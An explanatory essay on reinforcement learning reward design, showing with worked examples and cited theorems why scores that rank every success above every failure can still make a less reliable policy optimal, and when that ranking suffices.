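# Why ranking every successful trajectory above every failed one does not guarantee a success-maximizing policy

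## Ranking attempts and ranking policies

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called the agent, by trial and error. The agent acts, receives a numerical score, and adjusts its behaviour to raise its average score. Engineers use this method for robots, driving systems, game players, and language models that solve mathematical problems or operate software. Many of these tasks have a clear criterion of success, such as whether the answer is right or the car arrives. Designers usually add a second score, for example to reward short answers and quick drives, or to distinguish a failed attempt that got halfway from one that never started. They commonly limit the size of this second score so that every success outscores every failure. This ranks individual attempts correctly, but the behaviour with the highest average score may still not be the one that succeeds most often.

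### Attempts, policies and scores

A trajectory is one complete attempt at a task. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues, 2025) represents it as a sequence of steps, each consisting of a state, an action and the next state. Here, every trajectory ends in either success or failure.

A policy π is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) separates deterministic policies, which give one action probability 1 in each situation, from stochastic ones, which spread probability over several actions. Each policy produces a probability distribution over trajectories, and its success probability p(π) is the chance that a trajectory drawn from that distribution succeeds. The highest success probability that any available policy reaches is p*, and a policy that reaches it is success-maximizing.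 This maximum may be well below 1 if the task is hard or success depends partly on luck.

The scores at issue have the form

score = K × (1 for a success, 0 for a failure) + a,

where K is the success weight and a is the auxiliary score, scaled to lie between 0 and 1 unless stated otherwise. Recent work on language models supplies plenty of examples. He, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *To Think or Not to Think*, study a score that gives 1 for a correct answer and subtracts the length of the response as a fraction of the maximum length. Adding 1 to every score changes no comparison and puts theirs in the standard form, with K = 1 and a equal to the unused share of the length limit. Ma, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *ProCredit*, train agents that carry out tasks across several applications. Their score is 1 for completing the task plus half the fraction of acceptance checks that the final state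 passes.

A score has the trajectory ranking when every successful trajectory scores above every failed one. Any K above 1 guarantees this, because every success then scores at least K and every failure at most 1. Designers take care to ensure this property. *HAPO* (2025), a method for shortening model reasoning, explicitly requires it. In *Function-Structured Reinforcement Learning with Executable Verifiers for Mathematical Reasoning*, Liu and Xie (2026) derive it from their weights, which give a wrong answer at most 1.45 and a correct one in valid format at least 1.60. In *A-RSI*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) use an SMT solver, a program that checks whether logical formulas can be satisfied, to confirm that their bonuses for formatting and for stopping properly can never make a wrong answer score higher than a right one.

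### From outcomes to lotteries

Training does not pick a trajectory. It picks a policy, and it compares policies by their expected score, the average over all the trajectories that each might produce, weighted by probability:

J(π) = K × p(π) + E[a],

where E[a] is the average auxiliary score under π. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, point out that this is the same quantity as expected utility in utility theory, the mathematical account of choice under risk. In the language of that theory a policy is a lottery, a set of prizes with a probability attached to each, where the prizes are trajectories.

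Now the tempting inference. Every success outscores every failure; therefore the policy with the highest expected score succeeds most often. He and colleagues come close to it when they argue that correctness remains the principal term of their score and length a secondary one, so that the model will not over-optimize length and lose accuracy. (They have a further safeguard that owes nothing to this argument: for each question they reward length or brevity according to which half of the sampled responses, the longer or the shorter, was more accurate.)

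A ranking of outcomes does not determine a ranking of lotteries over those outcomes, as Freire and Delgado (2017) pointed out in *GUBS* for planning under uncertainty. Muslimani and colleagues therefore define the two rankings separately, ranking trajectories by their scores and distributions over trajectories by their expected scores.

For example, a delivery robot might have two routes. The main road always gets it there, but late. The shortcut gets it there early on 80% of days, but on the other 20% a blocked gate makes it fail. The auxiliary score rewards speed, giving 1 for an early arrival, 0.1 for a late one, and 0 for a failure. The table shows the scores under two success weights.

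| Outcome | Auxiliary score | Score, K = 1 | Score, K = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast success | 1 | 2 | 10 |
| Slow success (main road, certain) | 0.1 | 1.1 | 9.1 |
| Failure | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Shortcut: 80% fast success, 20% failure | 0.8 on average | 1.6 on average | 8 on average |

Both weights put the three outcomes in the same order and satisfy the trajectory ranking, but they favor different routes. With K = 9, the main road scores higher on average, 9.1 to 8. With K = 1, the shortcut scores higher, 1.6 to 1.1, so training that perfectly maximizes the reward will produce a robot that fails one day in five, even though a route that never fails was available. Failures in this example earn no auxiliary score, so rewarding failure is not the cause. Verma (2026), in *What Broke & Why*, a practitioner's book on this kind of training, recommends gating the reward on correctness when a model learns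 to exploit a score with several parts. Here, a gate that withheld the auxiliary score from failures would not change any number in the table.

The ranking leaves out how far apart the scores are. For any three outcomes in order, there is a probability at which a gamble between the best and the worst has the same expected score as the middle one. Knox and colleagues call this probability by its standard name, the indifference point. With K = 1 it is 1.1/2, or 55%, so a shortcut that works on more than 55% of days has a higher expected score than a guaranteed late arrival. With K = 9 it is 91%. The same order of outcomes is compatible with any indifference point strictly between 0 and 100%.

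In utility theory, any change of scores that keeps larger numbers larger preserves the order of outcomes. But the paper *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) notes in one of its proofs that preferences between lotteries survive only positive affine transformations. These multiply every score by the same positive number and add the same constant. Raising K from 1 to 9 is not such a transformation, because it leaves failure at 0 and multiplies the fast success by 5 but the slow success by about 8.3.

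In a textbook example, Knox's lecture slides *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems* give a successful drive a score of 10, a car that stays parked 0 and a crash −50. Everyone agrees with that order. A policy that drives well 90% of the time and crashes the other 10% has an expected score of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4, better than staying parked, and Knox marks this as a mismatch with what a human stakeholder wants. Lowering the crash score to −100 preserves the order of the three outcomes but reduces that policy's expected score to −1, below staying parked. The objection is the reverse of the one in the robot example, since a parked car never arrives and a designer who cared only about arrivals would accept the risk of a crash. In both cases, though, ranking the outcomes correctly does not guarantee ranking the policies correctly.

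Published score functions can also rank attempts correctly and policies incorrectly. Knox and colleagues tested nine from research on autonomous driving, first on how they ordered single outcomes and then on how they ordered lotteries over those outcomes. Seven failed the first test because they scored a drive that crashes halfway through above a car left parked. The other two passed the first test but failed the second. Even the most cautious of the nine would score a policy above leaving the car parked when that policy crashes about 2,000 times as often as the estimated rate for a drunk American driver of 16 or 17.

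Zhou, Raman and colleagues observe in *Tiered Reward* that preferences in goal-and-obstacle tasks form a complete order when the environment is deterministic, but involve trade-offs when it is random, such as whether a 5% better chance of reaching the goal is worth an 8% higher risk of hitting an obstacle. They drew 1,000 random sets of scores for a small grid world, always placing lava below ordinary squares and ordinary squares below the goal. In 90.5% of cases the resulting policy was Pareto-dominated, meaning that some other policy did at least as well at every point in time both at reaching the goal and at avoiding lava, and strictly better somewhere. This is weaker evidence on the present question than it looks, because the order applied to squares rather than whole attempts. Scores for each step on ordinary squares add up, so a long walk can total more than reaching the goal, and some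 of those sets of scores will have ranked failed attempts above successful ones.

### Where the uncertainty comes from

The outcome of the robot's shortcut depends on chance because a gate is sometimes blocked. Chance can also enter in other ways, and distinguishing them is useful because a designer who removes one source of chance may leave another in place.

The policy itself may randomize, as language models usually do in training. Liu and Xie, for example, sample four answers per problem at a temperature of 0.8, a setting that controls how much chance affects the choice of each next word. They evaluate the finished model with greedy decoding, which removes this source of chance by always choosing the most likely word.

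The environment may be random, so that the same action in the same state leads to different results. Traffic is the obvious case.

A policy may also succeed only some of the time because the agent lacks information. Ma and colleagues train an agent in AppWorld, a fully deterministic simulation of a collection of applications, but the agent sees only what its tool calls return, never the full state. In the visual puzzles of Liu and colleagues, a program might draw a bar chart from the stored values 18 and 11 and ask for the difference. The learner sees the chart and the question but not the stored values or the answer, 7. Nothing random happens after the puzzle appears, but a policy has to treat all situations that look alike to it in the same way. If those situations call for different actions, a fixed rule will succeed on some share of them and fail on the rest, and that share is its success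 probability.

All of this holds even when the policy is deterministic. A robot that takes the shortcut every day follows a deterministic policy, and the 20% comes from the road. The road need not be random either. If someone opens or shuts the gate the night before and the robot cannot see the gate until it arrives, the lottery and every number in the table stay the same. Deliberate randomizing would not help the robot's score. With K = 1, tossing a fair coin each morning to choose the route would give an expected score of 1.35, the average of 1.6 and 1.1, which is less than the 1.6 from always taking the shortcut. The policy's outcomes only need to be uncertain, whatever the cause. Randomness inside the policy does count when the agent cannot get rid of it, as when a model must sample its words and sometimes samples a wrong one.

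### Invariance, the gap and the spreads

Designers want the trajectory ranking to give the score invariance, which means that every policy that maximizes the expected combined score is also success-maximizing. With only the two routes available, the robot's score has invariance at K = 9 but not at K = 1.

The separation gap G is the lowest score of any successful trajectory minus the highest score of any failed one, so the trajectory ranking holds exactly when G is positive. The success spread w_S is the highest score among successes minus the lowest, and the failure spread w_F is the same difference among failures. Raising K increases G by the same amount and does not change either spread.

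| Score | Successes | Failures | G | w_S | w_F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot, K = 1 | 1.1 to 2 | 0 | 1.1 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Robot, K = 9 | 9.1 to 10 | 0 | 9.1 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Ma and colleagues | 1.5 | 0 to 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Liu and Xie | 1.60 to 4.30 | 0 to 1.45 | 0.15 | 2.70 | 1.45 |

The last two rows are calculated from the published weights and give the widest ranges those weights permit, which actual responses may not reach. Scores that rank every success above every failure can still space them differently. Ma and colleagues' score gives all successes the same value, because a completed task passes every check. Liu and Xie's score can give one correct solution 2.70 more than another for the quality of its code, but the worst success scores only 0.15 more than the best failure. This gap, G, is even smaller in He and colleagues' length score when it penalizes length. A correct answer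 that uses the whole limit scores 0 and a very short wrong one scores just under 0, so G is barely positive, while both spreads are close to 1.

G and the spreads depend only on the score, so a designer can compute them from the formula before training. Invariance also depends on what the available policies can achieve. If the robot's shortcut worked on only half the days, its expected score at K = 1 would fall to 1.0, below the main road's 1.1. Invariance would then hold, even though the three outcomes, their scores, the gap and the spreads would be unchanged. Ma and colleagues prove the ranking for every task, but their proof that the best policies stay the same also assumes that some policy can complete the task with probability 1.

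## How a policy that succeeds less often can score higher

Freire, Delgado and Reis (2019), in *An Exact Algorithm to Make a Trade-Off between Cost and Probability*, note that a planner that ranks every path that reaches the goal above every path that doesn't may still choose a policy that is less likely to reach the goal if that policy's cost is low enough. In each of the four examples below, every success scores higher than every failure, yet the policy with the higher expected score succeeds less often.

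### A bonus that only successes earn

Suppose a success scores K = 5 plus a speed bonus of up to 1, and a failure scores 0. Successes then score between 5 and 6, so the worst success beats any failure by five times the largest bonus.

A careful policy succeeds 90% of the time and never earns the bonus. Its expected score is 0.9 × 5 = 4.5. A hasty policy succeeds 80% of the time and always earns the full bonus when it does, for an expected score of 0.8 × 6 = 4.8. Training that maximizes the expected score will produce the hasty policy, which fails twice as often.

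For other weights, the careful policy scores 0.9K and the other policy scores 0.8(K + 1). The scores are equal at K = 8, which is the extra bonus earned on average (0.8) divided by the success probability given up (0.1). The careful policy scores higher only when K is above 8. The trajectory ranking holds for every positive K here, so the designer could not use it to check whether K was above or below 8.

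MiniGrid, a widely used collection of small navigation tasks, has this kind of reward. As Zhou and colleagues describe it, an attempt that reaches the goal scores 1 − 0.9 × (steps taken ÷ steps allowed), so every success scores at least 0.1, and any other attempt scores 0. A policy that always reaches the goal but uses 80% of the allowed steps averages 0.28. A policy that uses only 10% of them when it succeeds scores 0.91 each time, so it has a higher average if it succeeds more than about 31% of the time. This matters only in tasks that offer a choice between a fast, risky route and a slower, more reliable one. In a simple maze, the fastest route is often also certain to reach the goal.

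Freire and Delgado computed the best policies for a task that does offer this choice. An agent has to cross a river that runs down to a waterfall. It can walk to a distant bridge and cross safely, which takes 201 moves, or swim and risk being carried over the edge. Their auxiliary score shrinks exponentially with the number of moves, and an agent that goes over the waterfall scores zero. With K = 1, taking the bridge was best only in the strongest of the three currents they tried. In the two weaker currents, the best policy was to swim despite a small risk of drowning. The best policy still crossed with a probability above 96% in all three currents, so swimming reduced the probability of success only slightly.

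### Partial credit for failures

Now suppose a trajectory's score is c times its progress, plus 1 if it succeeds, where progress is the share of the task completed and equals 1 on success. With c = 0.5, the value Ma and colleagues use, every success scores 1.5 and no failure scores more than 0.5.

Suppose an agent has a limited number of turns. One policy starts with the hardest part of the task. It succeeds 50% of the time and makes no progress when it fails, so its expected score is 0.5 × 1.5 = 0.75. Another policy does the easy parts first and often runs out of turns on the hard one. It succeeds 40% of the time but completes 90% of the task when it fails, so its expected score is 0.4 × 1.5 + 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.87.

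For a general c, the hard-part-first policy scores 0.5 + 0.5c and the easy-parts-first policy scores 0.4 + 0.94c. The two scores are equal at c = 0.1/0.44, or about 0.227. Below that value, the hard-part-first policy, which is more reliable, scores higher.

All successes score the same here, so the extra points come entirely from failed attempts. Removing partial credit would rank the policies correctly, which it could not do in the bonus example. But partial credit is usually given to distinguish between failed attempts, and without it they would all score the same.

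### Discounting as a hidden auxiliary score

A score can reward speed without an explicit term for speed. Reinforcement learning often discounts rewards by multiplying them by a factor γ, slightly below 1, for every step of delay. If the only reward is 1 for success, a success after T steps is worth γ^T and a failure is worth 0, so every success still outscores every failure.

With γ = 0.95, a policy that always succeeds in 20 steps has an expected score of 0.95^20 = 0.358. A policy that succeeds in 5 steps 60% of the time and fails the other 40% of the time has an expected score of 0.6 × 0.95^5 = 0.464. The second policy scores higher, even though the designer asked only for success and it succeeds less often.

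If attempts last at most 50 steps, the slowest success is worth 0.077 and a one-step success 0.95. In the standard form, the score is therefore a success weight of 0.077 plus a speed bonus of up to 0.873, more than eleven times as large, so speed can outweigh success. Raising the reward for success from 1 to 1,000 would not help, because it would also multiply the speed bonus by 1,000. The certain policy would still score lower, at 358 against 464. The designer has to raise γ instead. The certain policy scores higher once γ exceeds about 0.967, the point at which 15 extra steps reduce the reward by exactly 40%.

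Two theorems by Freire and Delgado show that if reaching the goal earns a reward, a designer who knows the two policies being compared can choose a discount factor γ that favors the more reliable one, but no single γ works for every problem. In their setting each action has a cost, and discounting reduces later costs. By Theorem 4, for any two policies that differ in their probability of reaching the goal, the more reliable one has the lower expected discounted cost for every γ above some threshold, given the goal reward. If both policies always reach the goal, the same holds for the one with the lower expected cost. By Theorem 5, for any γ, however close to 1, there is some problem in which the more reliable policy has the higher discounted cost.

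The construction behind Theorem 5 offers the agent two actions. The safe action always reaches the goal, but at a high cost. The risky action costs 1 and reaches the goal 90% of the time, but otherwise leads to a dead end, where success is no longer possible and the agent incurs a cost of 1 per step forever. With γ = 0.95, a failed attempt costs 20 in total, so the risky action costs 1 + 0.1 × 19 = 2.9 on average. If the safe action costs 3, the risky action has the lower expected cost, even though a success at 3 is far better than a failure at 20. With γ = 0.99, the risky action costs 10.9 on average, which is still lower than the cost of a safe action that costs 11.

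Theorem 4 also depends on the order in which the designer chooses γ and the goal reward. In their proof, Freire and Delgado first find a number of steps within which the more reliable policy reaches the goal more often than the other policy would with unlimited time. They then raise γ until discounting over that many steps no longer cancels this advantage. Last, they choose a goal reward large enough to outweigh the costs. The reward required in their proof grows without limit as γ approaches 1.

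Suppose two routes have equal length and every move on them costs 1. The safer route leads to a dead end 10% of the time, and each move there costs 4. The riskier route leads to a dead end 15% of the time, but each move there costs only 2. Every success still costs less than every failure. Without a goal reward, the riskier route has the lower expected cost at every discount factor γ, because 15% of 2 is less than 10% of 4. A goal reward reverses this only if it exceeds 2/(1 − γ), which is 200 at γ = 0.99 and 2,000 at γ = 0.999. If the reward is fixed, moving γ closer to 1 eventually makes the riskier route score higher again.

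Teichteil-Königsbuch (2012), in *Stochastic Safest and Shortest Path Problems*, built a grid world with this difficulty. Its doors can close for good, and the cost of a dead end depends on which doors the agent used. Two standard planning algorithms, run with γ above 0.99, found policies that were less likely to reach the goal than the best one available, and no other value of γ would have solved the problem. On two puzzles from planning competitions, where all dead ends cost the same, both algorithms found the most reliable policy. One puzzle required a γ above 0.95 and the other only above 0.3, and Teichteil-Königsbuch notes that a designer cannot know the required value in advance.

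Discounting has a similar effect on language models. Ma and colleagues trained agents at three model sizes with and without it. With γ = 0.95, each extra turn before a reward cuts the credit that earlier turns receive for it by 5%, which they call a length tax. When every attempt in a group succeeded, the shortest received the highest average credit more than 90% of the time. Discounting lowered the task completion rate by about 3, 10 and 13 percentage points, from the smallest model to the largest. On the hardest tasks, the middle-sized model's attempts shortened from 31.2 turns to 24.1 on average, and its success rate fell from 19.4% to 9.8%.

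This comparison is between trained models rather than the best possible policies under each score, and discounting affected only one of the two parts of the training signal. Some of the drop in success may therefore come from poorer learning. Still, a hidden bonus for speed should produce shorter attempts and larger drops in success on tasks that need many turns, and Ma and colleagues found both.

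### Giving up

The policy with the highest expected score can even be one that never succeeds. Suppose a trajectory scores 10 for success or 0 for failure, plus an auxiliary score between 0 and 1, so that the worst success beats the best failure by 9. On a very hard task, a policy that attempts the task succeeds 5% of the time and gets no auxiliary score, so its expected score is 0.05 × 10 = 0.5. A policy that stops immediately always fails but gets the full auxiliary score, perhaps for brevity, so its expected score is 1.

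Trying would score higher than giving up if K were above 20 or if trying succeeded more than 10% of the time. The same score can therefore work well on moderately hard tasks but reward giving up on the hardest ones.

With a smaller weight K on success, giving up scores higher than trying on easier tasks too. Suppose K = 1 and the auxiliary score is the unused share of a length limit, as in He and colleagues' score when it penalizes length. An immediate wrong answer scores almost 1. A model that spends half the limit on a problem scores, on average, 0.5 plus its chance of success, so it has to be right about half the time to match the immediate wrong answer.

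Sometimes a larger penalty for failure does not help either. *Environment-Independent Task Specifications via GLTL* (Littman, Topcu and colleagues, 2017) gives an example in which success means reaching a goal without entering a bad state, such as bumping into a table. The agent can choose between two actions, the bump and the gamble. The bump enters a bad state once and then reaches the goal, so it never counts as a success. The gamble usually reaches the goal without entering a bad state, but if the agent slips, it stays in a bad state forever. Reaching the goal earns 1, each step in a bad state subtracts r, and the discount factor γ is 0.8.

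If the agent slips 10% of the time, any r above 0.16 gives the gamble the higher expected score. If it slips 30% of the time, no positive r gives the gamble the higher score. With a 30% slip rate and r = 1, for example, the bump scores −0.16 and the gamble about −0.75, although the gamble succeeds 70% of the time and the bump never does.

A clean success scores 0.64, a bump followed by the goal scores 0.64 − 0.8r, and a slip scores −4r, so the success ranks above both failures for any penalty r > 0. Raising r by 1 increases the separation gap by 0.8 but the failure spread by 3.2, so a harsher penalty mainly lowers the slip's score relative to the bump's. Littman and colleagues conclude that designers often have to change rewards when the environment changes. Their alternative records whether the agent has already touched a bad state, so that the first contact counts as failure and later contacts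 add nothing.

### Small gains on many attempts

In all four examples, switching to the less reliable policy loses the value of some successes and gains auxiliary score on other attempts. The table shows the loss and the gain separately.

| Example | Average loss from fewer successes | Average auxiliary gain | Net change in expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bonus for successes, K = 5 | 5 on 10% of attempts: 0.5 | 1 on 80% of attempts: 0.8 | +0.3 |
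| Partial credit, c = 0.5 | 1 on 10% of attempts: 0.1 | 0.5 × 0.44 more progress: 0.22 | +0.12 |
| Discounting, γ = 0.95 | 0.358 on 40% of attempts: 0.143 | 0.415 on 60% of attempts: 0.249 | +0.106 |
| Giving up, K = 10 | 10 on 5% of attempts: 0.5 | 1 on every attempt: 1 | +0.5 |

The trajectory ranking depends on how much a success is worth relative to the auxiliary score, but not on how often a change of policy affects each. In the bonus example, the hasty policy earns the bonus on eight times as many attempts as it loses a success, so a bonus worth more than an eighth of K is enough to make it score higher. Giving up earns the auxiliary score on 20 times as many attempts as it loses a success, so the threshold is only a twentieth of K. When a change of policy reduces the success probability only slightly, even a very small auxiliary score can outweigh the loss.

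### A weaker guarantee

Zhou and colleagues propose Tiered Reward, which is designed to rule out policies that are worse by any standard. They do not try to settle how much extra risk of hitting an obstacle is worth taking for a better chance of reaching the goal.

In the simplest version, every state is a goal, an obstacle or background, and reaching a goal or an obstacle ends the attempt. Wandering through background states forever earns a total discounted reward equal to the background reward divided by 1 − γ. The reward for a goal must be higher than this total, and the reward for an obstacle must be lower.

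*Tiered Reward Functions* (Zhou, Raman and colleagues, 2022), an earlier version of the paper, shows what can go wrong without this condition. In a grid world with γ = 0.9 and rewards of −1 for lava, −0.9 for ordinary squares and 0 for the goal, the resulting policy is Pareto-dominated. Reaching the goal in three steps scores −2.44, while falling into the lava after one step scores −1.8, so this reward does not even rank every successful trajectory above every failed one.

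Zhou and colleagues prove that every policy that maximizes a Tiered Reward is Pareto-optimal, meaning that no other policy dominates it. Under a Tiered Reward, the score for reaching a goal falls the longer the agent takes, but always stays above the score for wandering forever. The score for hitting an obstacle rises the longer the agent avoids it, but always stays below the score for wandering forever. A dominating policy would reach goals sooner or more often, or hit obstacles later or less often, without being worse in any other respect. Each of these changes raises the expected score, so a dominated policy cannot maximize the reward. The proof does not use the environment's probabilities, so a designer can build a Tiered Reward without knowing them.

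A Pareto-optimal policy does not necessarily have the highest chance of success. For example, rewards of −1 for an obstacle, 0 for background and 0.5 for a goal satisfy the Tiered Reward condition. With γ = 0.9, a policy that always reaches the goal in 20 steps has an expected score of 0.061. A policy that reaches it in 5 steps 60% of the time, and otherwise gets stuck in a background state, has an expected score of 0.177, so maximizing the Tiered Reward selects this faster policy. Neither policy Pareto-dominates the other, because the faster one is more likely to have reached the goal from step 5 to step 19, and the slower one is more likely to have reached it from step 20 on.

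## When the ranking is enough

In the examples so far, the less reliable policy scored higher because no policy could guarantee the highest-scoring kind of attempt. For instance, the robot could not guarantee an early arrival because a blocked gate sometimes stopped it. If some policy can guarantee the highest score, the trajectory ranking is enough for invariance, however small the separation gap.

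### A guaranteed top score

Suppose some available policy always gets the highest score that any available policy can get on any trajectory. If every successful trajectory scores higher than every failed one and success is possible, then every policy that maximizes the expected score succeeds with probability 1.

The proof has three steps. First, the best expected score is M, because one policy reaches it and no average can exceed the highest score. Second, a policy with an expected score of M must score M with probability 1, because no trajectory scores above M to make up for one that scores below it. Third, every trajectory that scores M is a success, because any success outscores every failure.

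In a deterministic environment with a fixed starting point, an unrestricted policy can guarantee the top score by repeating the actions of the highest-scoring trajectory. If the robot's gate were always open, the robot could take the shortcut, reach its destination early every day and score 2 at K = 1, so rewarding speed would not reduce reliability. To be unrestricted, a policy must be able to use memory, because a policy that always acts the same way in the same place cannot follow a trajectory that turns left at a junction the first time and right the second.

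The starting point may be random, as long as the policy can observe it. The proof then applies to each starting point separately. A maximizing policy always succeeds from starting points where success is possible, and every policy fails from the others, so invariance holds here even if p* is below 1.

*Self-Supervised Online Reward Shaping in Sparse-Reward Environments* (Memarian, Goo and colleagues, 2021) proves that two reward functions have the same optimal policies if transitions are deterministic and both functions put all trajectories in the same order, including ties. When transitions are deterministic, the value of an action is the score of the best trajectory that begins with it, so only the order matters.

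Adding an auxiliary score does not quite meet the theorem's condition. A reward for success alone scores all successful trajectories equally, but the auxiliary score ranks some above others, so a policy that takes a slow but certain route may stop being optimal. Invariance still holds, because it requires only that the policies that remain optimal succeed as often as possible.

### A success at the top

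The third step of the proof needs only that the highest-scoring trajectory is a success. Some failures may outscore other successes without affecting the result. The theorem of Tsao, Wagenmaker and Levine (2026), in *Learning Process Rewards via Success Visitation Matching for Efficient RL*, is a case of this kind. Their method speeds up the training of robots by rewarding each step for resembling past successes. It records how often each combination of state and action occurred at each step of successful episodes and of failed ones. Reaching success earns 1, and every step also earns

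λ × log(frequency among successes ÷ frequency among failures),

where the method limits the logarithm to between −β and β.

By their Theorem 4.1, every policy that maximizes this reward also maximizes the probability of success, for any positive λ and β and any collection of past episodes. The theorem requires deterministic transitions, but the starting state may be random.

The proof works backward from the last step. Once success is impossible, the agent is in a situation that no successful episode can pass through, so every remaining step earns the minimum, −λβ. An agent that keeps success possible earns at least this minimum on every step, plus 1 if it succeeds. An action that makes success impossible is therefore never the best one.

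This argument does not require the trajectory ranking, which can fail under this reward. With λβ = 0.5 and a ten-step episode, a failure that follows a familiar successful route for eight steps and then goes wrong can earn 8 × 0.5 − 2 × 0.5 = 3. A success by a route the agent has never tried earns 1 − 10 × 0.5 = −4. The failure scores higher than this success, but following the familiar route to the end earns 1 + 10 × 0.5 = 6, so the top trajectory is still a success.

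The proof fails when transitions are random. As Tsao and colleagues explain, it relies on the agent being able to succeed again from any state and action that led to success before. In a random environment, the earlier success may have been luck. Suppose an agent must choose once between an action that succeeds 90% of the time and another that succeeds 50% of the time. It has tried the first action ten times, with nine successes, and the second once, successfully. The second action has no recorded failures, so it earns the maximum bonus. With λ = 1 and β = 2, its expected reward is 2.5, including the step on which the episode ends, while that of the first action is about 2.4. The method keeps updating its records, and further attempts would reveal the second action's failures, so the error need not last. But the theorem's guarantee no longer holds for every collection of past episodes.

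Tsao and colleagues name the deterministic assumption as the main limitation of their theory. They also tested the method on a real robot arm, where the same action does not always have the same effect. It reached success rates above 80% on three tasks, with much less training than a success-only reward needed. These results are good evidence that the method speeds up learning, but they provide little evidence about invariance because each success rate was measured over only 20 attempts, too few to detect a loss of a few percentage points.

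### Equal scores for all successes

A second result allows the environment to be random. Suppose that p* = 1 and that every success has the same score, s. Then any positive separation gap G gives invariance. Every failure scores at most s − G, so a policy with success probability p has an expected score of at most

p × s + (1 − p) × (s − G) = s − (1 − p) × G.

If all successes score the same value s, a policy that always succeeds scores s, and a policy that sometimes fails scores less. This is a special case of the first result, since always succeeding guarantees the top score. It is useful because a designer can check from the formula alone whether all successes score the same.

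The score that Ma and colleagues use has this property. In one of their examples, a user asks an agent to move a wake-up alarm to 06:00 and disable two other alarms, called Gym and Work. Three acceptance checks test the three changes. Their score for an attempt is

S = R + c × (final progress − initial progress),

where R is 1 for success and 0 for failure, progress is the fraction of checks that the current state passes, and c is 0.5. An agent that only reads the list of alarms scores 0. If it moves the first alarm and disables Gym but forgets Work, it scores 0.5 × 2/3, or about 0.33. If it makes all three changes, it scores 1.5.

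Their Proposition 2 shows that every success scores higher than every failure for any positive c. A success passes every check, so it scores 1 + c × (1 − initial progress). A failure has R = 0 and final progress of at most 1, so it scores at most c × (1 − initial progress). All attempts at a task start with the same progress, so the difference is at least 1. Raising c does not reduce this difference, because the best possible failure and every success gain equally.

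By Proposition 3, if some policy can complete the task with probability 1, the policies that maximize the expected score are exactly those that maximize the probability of success. The expected score is the success probability plus c times the expected gain in progress. Neither success probability nor expected final progress can exceed 1, so the expected score is at most 1 + c × (1 − initial progress). A policy that succeeds with probability 1 reaches this limit, because success also means full progress, and any other policy falls short of it.

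Ma and colleagues add that Proposition 3 does not hold when the task is "unsolvable", and that maximizing the score then trades success probability for partial completion at a rate set by c. They regard this trade as the purpose of partial credit. The word "unsolvable" is a little misleading, because the trade arises when the best policy succeeds sometimes but not always. Many people would call such a task solvable, but Proposition 3 does not cover it. If no policy can succeed, every policy maximizes success probability, with p* = 0, and there is none to trade away.

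Hu, Pramanick and colleagues (2026), in *TEV*, use almost the same score to train agents on long computing tasks, such as rebuilding a company's sales database from damaged files. An attempt earns 0.25 times the progress made, plus 1 if it passes, so every pass scores 1.25 and no failure scores more than 0.25. They conclude that no single attempt can score higher by giving up completion for partial progress, but note that this preference can reverse for stochastic policies. They also say that their score changes the objective, unlike potential-based shaping with zero terminal potential, which leaves the best policies unchanged.

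### Certain success with unequal scores

When successes differ in score, the ranking does not guarantee a success-maximizing policy, even if p* = 1. Suppose one policy always succeeds, but slowly, with an auxiliary score of 0. Another succeeds quickly 90% of the time, with an auxiliary score of 1, and otherwise fails and scores 0. If each success adds a bonus of K, the slow policy has an expected score of K and the fast one has 0.9 × (K + 1), so the fast policy scores higher whenever K is below 9.

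At K = 8, for example, the certain policy scores 8 on average and the fast policy scores 8.1, even though the worst success scores 8 points more than every failure and successes differ by only 1 point. The first result does not apply because no policy can guarantee the top score of 9, and the second does not apply because the successes score differently.

A designer could restore the second result by canceling the auxiliary score whenever an attempt succeeds. *ELLA* (Mirchandani, Karamcheti and Sadigh, 2021), an earlier method for agents that follow written instructions, does this. Given an instruction such as "put the red ball next to the green key", the agent earns a bonus λ the first time it completes each simpler instruction that helps, such as going to the red ball. If the agent completes the whole task, the method subtracts all the bonuses at the last step, so a success earns what it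 would have earned without them. A failed attempt keeps its bonuses.

To keep failures below successes, Mirchandani and colleagues require

λ < γ^H × r_H ÷ (number of simpler instructions),

where γ is the discount factor, H is the maximum number of steps and r_H is the reward for succeeding on the last of them. Even a failure that collects every bonus then earns less than the slowest success. This is a trajectory ranking.

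They then argue for policy invariance (the same policies are optimal with and without the bonuses) in every state from which the agent can still solve the task. Their proof sketch takes a state from which an optimal policy needs at least k more steps. From there the agent can solve the task in k steps or more, or collect bonuses without solving it. Solving the task always earns more than only collecting bonuses, and solving it sooner earns more, so the best policy solves it in k steps.

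The notation allows random transitions, but the argument applies only to single outcomes, where a policy either solves the task or doesn't. With random transitions, a policy may solve the task on some attempts and only collect bonuses on others, and the argument does not cover comparisons between two such policies. The argument is sound if transitions are deterministic and the agent can see the state, because some policy is then certain to succeed in k steps.

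The size of the possible error depends on λ. One of Mirchandani and colleagues' tasks has 36 simpler instructions, a limit of 128 steps and a discount factor of 0.99, and a success earns 20 times MiniGrid's reward. The bound on λ is about 0.015, which is tiny compared with a success after 20 steps, worth about 14 after discounting. They point out that larger bonuses can speed up learning, and that a designer who knows more about the task can use a looser bound. If the best policy needs at most 20 steps, the bound rises to about 0.39.

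Suppose that the outcome is random, all successes take 20 steps, and λ is just under the looser bound. A policy that succeeds 50% of the time and earns no bonuses when it fails scores 0.5 × 14.06, or about 7.0. Another policy succeeds 45% of the time and collects five bonuses in each failure, worth about 1.8 in total after discounting. It scores 0.45 × 14.06 + 0.55 × 1.8, or about 7.3. The bonuses make the less successful policy score higher, even though every failure still earns far less than any success.

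Even a complete proof would show only that the bonuses preserve whatever the original reward favored. That reward, like MiniGrid's, can favor a fast, risky route. If every success received the same reward, without discounting, the second result would apply whenever p* = 1, even with random transitions.

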